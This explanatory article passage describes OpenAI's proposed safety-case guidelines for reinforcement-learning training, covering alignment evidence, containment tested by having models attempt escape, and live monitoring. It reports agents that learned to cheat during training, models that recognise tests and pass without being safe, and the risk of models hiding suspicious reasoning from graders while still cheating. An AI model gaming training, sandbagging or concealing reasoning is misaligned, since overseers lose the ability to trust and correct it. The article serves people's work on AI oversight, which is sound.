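A developer has to decide whether such incomplete evidence is enough to justify deploying a system. Other industries make similar decisions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has to explain why the test results support that conclusion, not just list them.

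On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases that cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which its agents had learned to cheat. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines do not cover a model's later use inside or outside the company. They combine evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring.

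A safety case built on these guidelines might argue that the model is unlikely to attempt something harmful, that it couldn't reach outside systems if it tried, and that staff would notice and stop it if it did. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Work that could support it |
|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Remove training tasks that reward cheating, and track how often the model recognises tests |
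| It couldn't get out | Have versions of the model attack the test environment and its surroundings, then fix any weaknesses |
| Staff would notice and stop it | Monitor agents live, pause a run automatically when an alert is serious enough, and keep records that nobody can alter |

The guidelines would also stop automatic graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. If graders could penalise suspicious reasoning, training might teach the model to leave it out while continuing to cheat, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. The guidelines also cover investigations of misalignment incidents, according to the summary in OpenAI's *Research and releases*.

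Interpretability could strengthen the first claim, although it isn't one of the three parts. For example, repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on a new model would address a specific weakness in the argument, even if researchers understood little else about the model.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways as they become more capable. By November it had begun to use them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), models now need a safety review before they move to the next stage of development, and the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

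During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it is less certain that the model is aligned. It can test containment fairly directly by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. After release, the model has to reach outside systems to be useful, so the case for its safety depends more on controls over what it may do and on evidence that it is aligned. Evidence of alignment is the hardest to get, because a model that can detect when it is being tested can pass without being safe.
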